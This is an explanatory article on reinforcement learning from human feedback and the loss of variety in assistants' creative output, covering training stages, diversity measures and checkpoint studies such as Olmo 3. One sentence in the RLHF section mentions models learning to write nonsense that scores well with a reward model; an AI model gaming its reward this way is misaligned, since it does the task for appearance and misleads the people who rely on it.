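# Alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback for creative and exploratory AI output

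## How preference training works, and what counts as creative output

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and most leading chat assistants since then have gone through some form of it. People rate these assistants' answers highly. But when asked repeatedly for something with many good versions, such as a story, a shop name or an idea for an experiment, an assistant tends to give similar answers. Researchers have proposed many alternatives and additions to RLHF that might keep the quality and bring back the variety. Judging them requires some knowledge of what happens to a model between its first training and its release, and a definition of "creative" that applies to a machine's output.

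### From base model to assistant

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. In a short story about a bear, "The bear" might continue with "was", "had" or "climbed". Each draw changes which tokens are likely afterwards, so two runs from the same opening soon diverge.

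A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token.

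A base model asked for a story will not reliably write one. It treats the request as the opening of a document, which it may well continue with a second writing exercise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" correctly, then drifts into calendar trivia and stray web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the Llama model further, gives the president's name and dates of office and stops.

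Training after the base model is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, the number that training reduces. For example, training on a request and a decent story about a bear makes the model more likely to produce similar text after that request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Tülu 3 used around a million examples, most of them written by other models.

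Writing a good story is hard, and picking the better of two is much easier. So in the next step the model writes several bear stories for the same request, and a rater ranks them. OpenAI hired a team of 40 contractors for this work and gathered rankings on 33,000 prompts. The developer then fits a reward model to the rankings. This is a language model altered so that its output is a single number, r, for a given request and answer. The usual way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired contests:

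P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two stories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring story a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P over the pairs.

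A reward model of this kind scores one story at a time, with no information about whether the assistant has already told the same story to a thousand other people. It also combines all the raters' preferences into a single score. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites agreement rates of only 63% to 77% (between raters, or between raters and researchers), and notes that current techniques treat the disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference prevails. Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator always values one type of output at 1, and values another at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. The second type is worth 4 on average but loses most of the comparisons. A strange story that a minority of readers would love can lose in much the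 same way.

Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to change the model. The model writes stories, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) so that the tokens of high-scoring stories become more likely. The quantity it maximizes is

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the SFT model. It is calculated by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities over answers sampled from the trained model. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference model, while a small β lets it move further away to increase reward.

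Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Without it, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often learn to write nonsense that scores well. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a reason more relevant to variety. Maximizing reward alone is a flawed objective even if the reward is right, because the best policy collapses to writing the single highest-scoring bear story every time. With the penalty, the ideal solution is a reweighted version of the reference model, which in theory can still produce many different stories.

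Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines an answer's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model, and puts that score into the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on a pair therefore raises the probability of the chosen story relative to the rejected one, without sampling new stories. Preference training is the common name for RLHF, DPO and related methods.

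Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with a program that checks the answer, in tasks such as mathematics or code. Many developers run it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each against the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these differences into scores of about +1.7 and −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the others less likely. No such check exists for a bear story, but an assistant that writes one today has probably been through a good deal of RLVR on other tasks.

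The order of these stages is no longer fixed. DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale RLVR, then SFT on about 800,000 samples, then a mixed round that used both verifiable rewards and preference reward models. Some 2026 recipes train separate specialist models, then combine their skills by training one model to learn from all of them. Lambert reports nine such specialists for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Because recipes vary this much, it is risky to blame RLHF for a finished assistant's habits without examining each stage.

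### What preference training was for

OpenAI's researchers noted that GPT-3, their 2020 base model, predicted the next token of a web page, while its users wanted it to follow instructions helpfully and safely. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, closed much of that gap. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where answers should rely only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

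By Ouyang and colleagues' count, 45.6% of the prompts in their comparison data asked for generated text and another 11.2% for brainstorming. One of their illustrative prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. Preference training therefore earned its reputation partly on open-ended requests, and there is no reason to doubt that the single answers were better. But a win rate compares one answer with another, so it doesn't measure whether a hundred bear stories from the same model differ. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated note on the writer Gwern's website, argues that the problem persists because the default answer improves visibly, while the loss of variety shows only across a large body of output.

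### Originality, value and divergent thinking

Psychologists mostly define creativity as requiring both originality and effectiveness, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called the standard definition in a much-cited 2012 article. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, illustrate this with an airplane made of cinderblocks, which is original but useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful but unoriginal. They propose multiplying the two qualities, each raised to a weighting exponent, instead of adding them, so that a zero in either gives a zero overall.

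In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise to the criteria, calling a person creative if they can produce things or thoughts that are "new, surprising, and valuable". She then separates two senses of "new". An idea may be new to the person who has it, or new in human history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve has had a creative idea in the first sense, although Shakespeare made the comparison first. The distinction is hard to apply to a language model, since it is difficult to establish what is new to a system trained on much of the written record. It is still useful for judging the output, because a bear story can be new to the child who asked for it and nearly identical to the one every other child got.

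Not everyone accepts the value condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) surveys the objections, including Alison Hills and Alexander Bird's example of an elaborate torture device that might still be a creative invention even though it kills its victims too quickly to serve its purpose. Others require that an agent made the thing, which may exclude machines altogether. Kim and Runco hold that purely AI-generated work lacks authentic intention and so counts as "artificial creativity" at most. Someone choosing a training method can leave the dispute about agency open and ask only whether the output is original and good. The test still has to include value, because a high enough temperature will make any model produce what Kant called "original nonsense".

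Divergent thinking is a narrower idea that means producing many different ideas in response to one open question. Psychologists commonly test it by asking people to do this. Benedek (2026), in *Creativity*, traces the concept to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who contrasted it with convergent thinking, the kind that leads to a correct solution. A single story can be original, but divergence requires a set of different ones, so a model that writes the same excellent, unusual bear story on every request shows no divergence.

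### Variety among answers, models and people

Sameness can appear in three places. One model may give similar answers each time someone asks it for a bear story. Models from different companies may give similar answers to each other. And people who use a model may produce work that is more alike than what they would have written without one.

Variety within one model's output is different from variety across models. If each model kept repeating its own bear story, a class of pupils using ten different models would still hand in ten different plots. If every model instead drew evenly from the same fifty plots, each would be varied, but the pupils would gain nothing by switching models. Models can become alike through imitation. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, developers have used ChatGPT so widely to write and rate training data that models without any RLHF of their own pick up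 its manner. People's work can also become more alike, even when AI helps each person individually. Benedek cites a 2024 paper by Doshi and Hauser for the view that generative AI can amplify human creativity; its title adds that AI "reduces the collective diversity of novel content".

Whether variety matters depends on the task. It matters in fiction, brainstorming and the search for hypotheses, where researchers need several rival explanations to test rather than the same one repeated ten times. It isn't useful in arithmetic or in questions about the safe dose of a drug, because if the answers differ, some of them are wrong. For those tasks, training that removes the variation is working as intended.

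### The first reports of mode collapse

Diversity collapse, which many papers call mode collapse, is the loss of variety among a model's answers to the same prompt. The term "mode collapse" came to be used for language models largely because of Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus. Janus compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with the base model davinci. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply each time, saying that there is no one answer. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model spread its probability fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

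The post originally blamed RLHF in its title. Janus then learned from several credible sources that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF, and added a correction. OpenAI had said that it trained its deployed InstructGPT models with a "similar but slightly different" method that used the same human feedback data. The best-known early evidence against RLHF therefore came from a model trained without it. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, disputed that RLHF plays a special role. One commenter was unconvinced, and pointed out that ChatGPT tended to write rhymed verse even after users explicitly asked it not to rhyme.

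By 2023, lists of RLHF's problems routinely included this effect. Casper and colleagues classed it as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could address it. They suggested that it occurs because reinforcement learning rewards a model for giving high-scoring answers with high probability, whereas earlier training rewarded it for matching the spread of its data. They also noted that collapse can be beneficial. If a model assigns 90% probability to "yes", it should answer "probably" every time rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" once. But some preferences concern the spread of outputs. Their example is gender balance, which can be achieved only across many stories about a doctor.

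### What "alternative" can mean

Proposals described as alternatives to RLHF fall into four kinds. The first replaces human preferences as the training signal, for instance with an automatic check or with many good answers to each request for the model to imitate. The second keeps the preferences but changes how the model is trained on them, through the choice of story pairs, the loss or the size of β. The third adds variety to the training goal, so that a bear story earns more reward when it differs from the other stories in its group. The fourth leaves the trained model unchanged and instead adjusts the wording of the prompt, the sampling procedure or a set of personas (descriptions of a person or role for the model to speak as). Someone who uses a commercial assistant through a chat window can try only the methods of this fourth kind that work through the prompt. The other three kinds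 require training data, computing power and access to the model's weights.

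## Measuring variety and originality

To test whether a model keeps writing the same story, researchers choose prompts with many good answers, sample a fixed number of answers to each at the same settings, discard the bad ones, and count how many different answers remain. The choices they make at each step can change the result.

### Prompts, samples and a quality floor

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures variety with 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, which cover random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), factual questions with many right answers (a capital city in Africa), creative writing and matters of opinion. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected the requests likely to have varied answers, and its choices matched the researchers' labels 85% of the time in a check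 of 100 requests.

A single prompt is weak evidence of how varied models' answers are in general. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real open-ended requests, but their best-known example is a single request for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers of 25 models formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested twelve topics on 15 mostly newer models and found that time produced the least variety within a model.

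NoveltyBench samples ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1, and some 2026 papers sample between 16 and 64. Many researchers also set top-p, usually to 0.9 or 0.95. This limits each token choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least that value.

A measure of variety that ignores quality can rank a weak model above a better one. Of the 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested in early 2025, the small Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers, averaging 6.7 out of ten. GPT-4o averaged only 2.9 but scored higher than Llama when quality was also counted. In *Creative Priming* (2026), Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues therefore discard weak answers before measuring the spread of the rest. For open-ended prompts, the quality score often comes from a reward model, so a strange but good story may be discarded.

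### From counting words to counting ideas

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. A plain version divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. Long answers do badly on this, because common words keep coming back. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divides instead by the number of different n-grams that random drawing would produce:

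EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

Here U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) averages the result for n from 1 to 5. Drawing 1,000 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would give about 990 different ones, so a text of that length with 400 different tokens scores 0.40. The plain ratio is also 0.40, so the adjustment barely changes the score at this length, and short answers can still look more diverse than long ones. EAD also pools all the answers, so repetition within one story lowers the score just as repetition between stories does. It ignores meaning too, so the same plot retold in different words counts as variety.

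Semantic diversity, the difference in meaning between answers, needs another tool. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For K answers, the mean pairwise distance is

D = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ cos(i, j)

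where the sum runs over every pair of answers. Suppose a model writes four bear stories that form two identical pairs, and the pairs are wholly unlike each other. Four stories make six pairings. Two of these have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, so the mean is 4/6, or 0.67.

The Vendi score uses the same cosines to estimate how many different answers there are. It arranges them in a K × K table, divides every entry by K and takes the table's eigenvalues, λ, which add up to 1:

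Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

For the four bear stories the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is 2.

| Four stories | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Different stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unlike them | 0.50 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| All unlike each other | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Real answers to one prompt are never this far apart, because they share a topic, a language and usually a length. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically have a cosine of 0.70 to 0.72. If bear stories from different pairs had a cosine of 0.7, the mean distance would be 0.2 and the Vendi score about 1.5, even though there would still be two distinct stories. So the Vendi score isn't a literal count of ideas, and scores from different embedding models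 aren't comparable. The Vendi score and the mean distance also use the same cosines, so one can't independently confirm the other.

Entailment-based diversity measures whether answers contradict each other. For each pair of answers, a classifier estimates the probability that the first implies the second and the probability that the first contradicts the second. The program subtracts the contradiction probability from the implication probability, averages the results over all pairs in both orders, and subtracts that average from 1. The score is near 0 for answers that imply each other, 1 for unrelated answers and more than 1 for contradictory ones. This is useful for opinions, where two essays can share a subject and vocabulary but take opposite sides. But these classifiers are trained on single sentences, so the program has to compare longer answers one sentence at a time, matching sentences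 by position. Karouzos and colleagues note that a high score may reflect either a range of views or incoherence.

Zhang and colleagues count the distinct answers a model gives. They treat two answers as different if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a bear story with the same plot and new names doesn't count. They labelled 1,100 pairs by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the remaining 100, it agreed with the human label 79% of the time. To score a model, a program goes through ten of its answers in order, comparing each with a random member of every class found so far. It adds the answer to the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. The score is the number of classes. Mistakes can build up because a new answer has to be judged different from every existing class. If the classifier wrongly matched one in five different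 pairs, independently each time, a new idea compared with five existing classes would count as new only about a third of the time.

The same benchmark combines variety with quality in a second score:

utility = ((1 − p) / (1 − p^k)) × Σ p^(i−1) × u_i

The sum includes only the first answer in each class. Here u_i is the quality of answer i, from 1 to 10, k is the number of answers, and p is the chance that a user asks for another answer, which the researchers set at 0.8. If the four bear stories are two copies of one followed by two copies of the other, and each has a quality of 8, the utility is 4.4. At the same quality, the utility would be 2.7 for one story repeated four times and 8 for four different stories.

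A language model can also label the idea in each answer. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 note what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. They then computed an effective number of ideas, using the Vendi formula with each idea's share in place of the eigenvalues. The effective number was 6.2, even though 80% of the answers contained a river, partly because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, it was 1.9. Reporting the share of the most common idea as well is useful because a few list-like answers can change the effective number so much.

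### Variety that was only errors

A base model that gives eight different wrong answers to a sum looks more varied than an assistant that answers correctly every time. To separate variety among correct answers from variety due to errors, Karouzos and colleagues use tasks with checkable answers and compute the mean pairwise distance twice, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the base model Olmo 3 had a distance of 0.41 among all its answers but only 0.12 among the working programs. For the finished Instruct model, both figures were 0.09, so nine-tenths of the apparent loss of variety came from removing broken programs. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format, 83% of the loss remained when only correct answers were compared.

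The second calculation needs at least two correct answers to a prompt. This excludes problems that a weak base model nearly always fails, so the comparison is weighted towards easier ones. In fiction, a minimum quality standard has to replace correctness, which raises doubts about who or what sets that standard.

### Originality and the psychologists' tests

A model can write ten different stories that are all clichés. Albalak and colleagues therefore distinguish diversity, which is the distance between a model's answers, from deviation, which is an answer's mean distance from another model's ordinary answers to the same prompt. A story's difference from the other stories counts only if the story is good enough and far enough from those ordinary answers. This measures novelty relative to a model's usual output, which is much easier to establish than novelty in human history.

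Psychologists have older tests of variety and originality. The Alternative Uses Test names an everyday object, such as a brick, and gives people a few minutes to list unusual uses for it. Scorers count the uses and the categories they cover, and rate how original the uses are. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program takes the first seven valid nouns, averages the embedding distances over their 21 pairs and multiplies by 100. This is the same mean pairwise distance, applied to words within a single answer.

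*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) reviews earlier comparisons in which models often outscored people on such tests. These results are hard to interpret. A model can list five hundred uses for a brick, so comparing it with a person is informative only if the tester fixes the number of uses, and many published answers are probably in its training data. The Divergent Association Task has a worse problem, because a model that gave the same ten words on every request would get the same high score each time. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well too. Psychologists value these tests because people's scores correlate with other signs of creativity, but there is little reason to assume the same link in a language model. The brick question is still a good prompt if the researcher asks it many times and compares the answers with each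 other.

### When the scores disagree with each other and with people

Wording can grow more varied while meaning converges. When Karouzos and colleagues gave story prompts to Olmo 3, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think version, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. EAD alone would have suggested a large gain in variety. Some of its rise may reflect the base model repeating itself within a story, which EAD penalizes, but the fall in embedding distance is still large. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had already found that n-gram measures track changes in temperature well but detect differences in content poorly.

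Embeddings also miss some kinds of similarity. To identify these, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared embedding similarity with 24 other measures, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers, with three annotators per pair, first for overall similarity and then separately for similarity in meaning and in form. Meaning mattered more to the overall rating, but form had an effect of its own.

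The embedding score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order. Its correlation with the ratings of form was 0.14, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of this size. Using the same embedding model to match individual sentences between answers raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61. Even BLEU, an old measure of shared word sequences, reached 0.54. Ratings of form followed the use of lists most closely, then length and headers. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the annotators gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form. Ninety pairs are too few for a firm ranking of the measures. The researchers had also edited some pairs to change the form and keep the content, so ordinary answers might show a somewhat closer link between embeddings and form. Still, a correlation of 0.42 is a weak basis for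 the confident claims that embedding scores are often used to support.

The choice of measure changes the conclusion about whether models are alike. Qiu and colleagues tested 18 models, mostly small ones, on 279 open-ended prompts. They expressed the similarity between models as

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

where the random distance comes from pairs drawn across all prompts and models. N is 1 if another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 if it is no closer than a random pair. With embeddings, the three distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so N was 0.91. With BLEU it was 0.34, and for the way answers end it was 0.10. The models said similar things in different words, and signed off in their own ways.

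The trend over time also depends on the measure. Across five families of open-weight models released between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, while the distance measured by sentence matching rose by 9.6%. Answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew less alike on 14 of 21. The sizes and designs of the models also changed over those years, so these figures can't establish what caused the trend.

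A high similarity score also needs a suitable baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* treats a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its baseline is pairs of answers to different prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt would look alike against that baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, though much less than the original comparison suggests.

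The best baseline would be a set of human answers, but these are getting hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers, suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and left them out. Zhang and colleagues had eight members of their team answer the 100 prompts they had written. They treat the results as a lower bound on human variety because all eight work or study at the same university.

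Embedding scores can also rise without a clear increase in the number of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of the spread across all 15 models more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas went from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. Neither result is secure, because the labelling model failed to classify far more of the new answers than of the earlier ones. The researchers argue that length doesn't explain the gain, since the poet prompt produced the shortest answers of the six wordings tested, but this argument fails if short answers inflate the score.

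Using one language model to judge another's variety is also difficult because models tend to rate text that resembles their own more highly. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet validated any measure of sameness in meaning against human judgement at the scale at which researchers now use such measures. Until somebody does, a result deserves much more trust if it holds for an embedding measure, a count of distinct answers and a reading by people than if it holds for only one of them.

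### Sample size and temperature

Counts of distinct answers grow with the number of draws, and they grow fastest for a model with one common answer and many rare ones. If a model wrote the same bear story 80% of the time and spread the rest evenly over twenty others, ten draws would produce about three different stories on average, and 64 draws between ten and eleven. A count from NoveltyBench, which draws ten answers, therefore isn't comparable with one from a paper that drew 64. The Vendi score also depends on sample size, but less strongly. For a model that chooses evenly between two unlike stories, it averages 1.75 over samples of four and approaches 2 as the samples grow. The mean pairwise distance for that model averages 0.5 at any sample size; the worked example gave 0.67 because its four answers were split exactly evenly between two stories.

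Temperature has a limited effect on measured variety, at least within the usual range. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the developers of Olmo 3 recommend 1.0 for the base model. Compared with the recommended settings, the lower temperature reduced the base model's EAD score by 18%, its embedding distance by 11% and its entailment score by 3%. Variety of wording fell most, which fits Tevet and Berant's earlier finding that sampling settings mainly control form. The choice of temperature can't account for the 62% drop in embedding distance after one version's supervised fine-tuning, because it lowered that measure by only 11%.

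## Finding where in training variety is lost

To find which stage of training reduces a model's variety, researchers give the same prompts to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage, and measure how much the answers vary. Comparing only the base model with the finished assistant shows the total loss but not the stage that caused it. Most companies don't release intermediate checkpoints, so the most useful evidence comes from open models, especially the Tülu and Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI.

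### Early comparisons that blamed preference training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, supplied much of the early evidence against RLHF. They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries per post from each version for 500 posts. The RLHF summaries varied much less in wording and in embedding distance, though entailment-based diversity hardly differed. GPT-4, used in place of a human rater to judge quality, also favoured the RLHF summaries more often than the SFT ones, even when the task switched to news articles.

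The comparison starts from the SFT model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. It also concerns short summaries. When the researchers tried the same measures on models trained to follow general instructions, which is closer to asking for a bear story, they saw no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. They suspected the measures work poorly on long answers. Giving the KL penalty more weight lowered quality, as expected, but it also lowered variety.

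In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether a model can stand in for a population of people. They had models simulate 150 people and name, twice for each person, the colour associated with each of 199 words. A real person's two answers differ less from each other than from other people's answers. The researchers scored the size of this gap, and human participants averaged 15.82. No model came close. According to the Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, models with preference training mostly scored the same as or lower than their counterparts without it.

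Only two of the study's five model pairs isolate preference training. One pair, the only one with a true base model, compares Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, which had gone through SFT as well as RLHF. Two others compare Mistral's and Google's own instruction-tuned models with Zephyr models, which Hugging Face had built separately from the same base models, so the SFT data differed too.

Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared only a base model and its aligned version. Average entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token, was 1.48 in the base model and 0.96 in the aligned one. Mohammadi blames RLHF for the drop and calls the aligned model incapable of semantically diverse output. Neither conclusion follows, because the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of post-training, and an entropy of 0.96 per token still allows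 an enormous number of different hundred-word stories.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested the training stages separately, using Llama 3.1 and the Tülu 3 models built on it. They asked each model 1,500 times for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, while the trained models strongly favoured 7, with the SFT version the least skewed of these. They also had the models play games that reward unpredictability. In hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places, and an opponent that could read the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the models with 70 billion parameters. A perfectly random player would score about 71 at hide and seek and 0 at rock paper scissors.

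| Checkpoint | Hide and seek | Rock paper scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 51.0 | −15.0 |
| After SFT | 6.2 | −21.3 |
| After DPO | −30.2 | −34.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |

At hide and seek, SFT accounts for 45 of the 85 points lost, so more than half the loss came before any preference training. At rock paper scissors, SFT accounts for only about a third and DPO for the rest. The paper's title attributes the loss to alignment in general, which is fair because both SFT and preference training contributed.

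West and Potts also held four small poetry contests, each on an everyday topic. Paid raters compared four-line poems from the base model and two finished assistants. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests, but it never wrote the most pleasant one and won only one contest on overall preference. Across the contests, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. This is weak evidence, since there were only five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests that a reward model fitted to such judgements would reward originality little, if at all.

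### Three training routes from one base model

Later papers disagreed about which stage reduces variety. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured each step in a controlled series of models and found that SFT and reward-based training affected different kinds of diversity, one in the model's next-token predictions and the other in its finished answers. Karouzos and colleagues noted that other researchers had attributed the loss to DPO in story generation and to SFT in reasoning, and suspected that the training data mattered as much as the method.

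Researchers could use Olmo 3 to study where variety is lost because the Allen Institute published checkpoints and data for three training routes from the same base model. The Think route teaches the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT data consist of about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct route produces a model that answers directly, and its 2.2 million SFT examples come from a broader mix of sources, including several versions of GPT. Both routes continue with DPO and then RLVR. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

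The study covered 13 models of 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three checkpoints each from Think and Instruct, and six versions of RL-Zero with different rewards or lengths of training. The 15 tasks ranged from summaries, arithmetic and code to fiction and contested values. The researchers sampled 16 answers to every prompt, removed any written-out reasoning, and measured how much the remaining text varied. The table gives the mean embedding distance as a share of the base model's, averaged over all tasks.

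| Route | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity at SFT and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% at RLVR. Instruct was down 38% after SFT, then lost another 23% at DPO and 5% at RLVR. DPO removed 37% of the diversity Instruct had left after SFT, but only 11% of what Think had left, so Instruct's larger loss isn't only because it had more to lose. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that after Think's narrow SFT, the preferred and rejected answers in each pair were both close to what the model would write anyway, so training on them changed little.

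The 38% loss of variety reported for Instruct's SFT is measured against the base model, but that training started from the Think model after SFT. The Think model had only 38% of the base model's variety left, and Instruct's SFT raised that to 62%. The full sequence of changes was therefore −62, +24, −23 and −5 percentage points. Nobody knows how the same data would have affected the base model directly. The researchers attribute the increase to the wider range of sources, but the two datasets also differ in their use of reasoning and in the tasks they cover, and retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. A proper test would train the same base model twice, on data that differ only in the number of models that wrote the answers.

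The study also provides less evidence about RLHF than its place in this debate suggests, because the DPO pairs came mainly from other models rather than human raters, and the final stage used RLVR. It shows that a model can lose most of its variety without RLHF, but not how much RLHF would have removed from the same starting point.

To test whether reasoning before answering makes the Think model's answers alike, the researchers made the Think checkpoints skip their reasoning. Accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 32%, but variety did not return. The slight exception was fiction, where embedding distance rose by 0.046, compared with a total loss of about 0.34 since the base model. A user therefore can't recover much variety by making a reasoning model answer directly.

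On story prompts, the base model's 16 answers had a Vendi score of 6.9, while those of the finished Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as the judge, preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of those wins may have been easy, because a base model given a story prompt may not write a story at all. Broken or off-topic text probably also accounts for some of the base model's 6.9. The researchers could remove wrong answers to sums but had no way to remove such text, so nobody knows how much of the drop from 6.9 to 2.6 was a loss of good stories.

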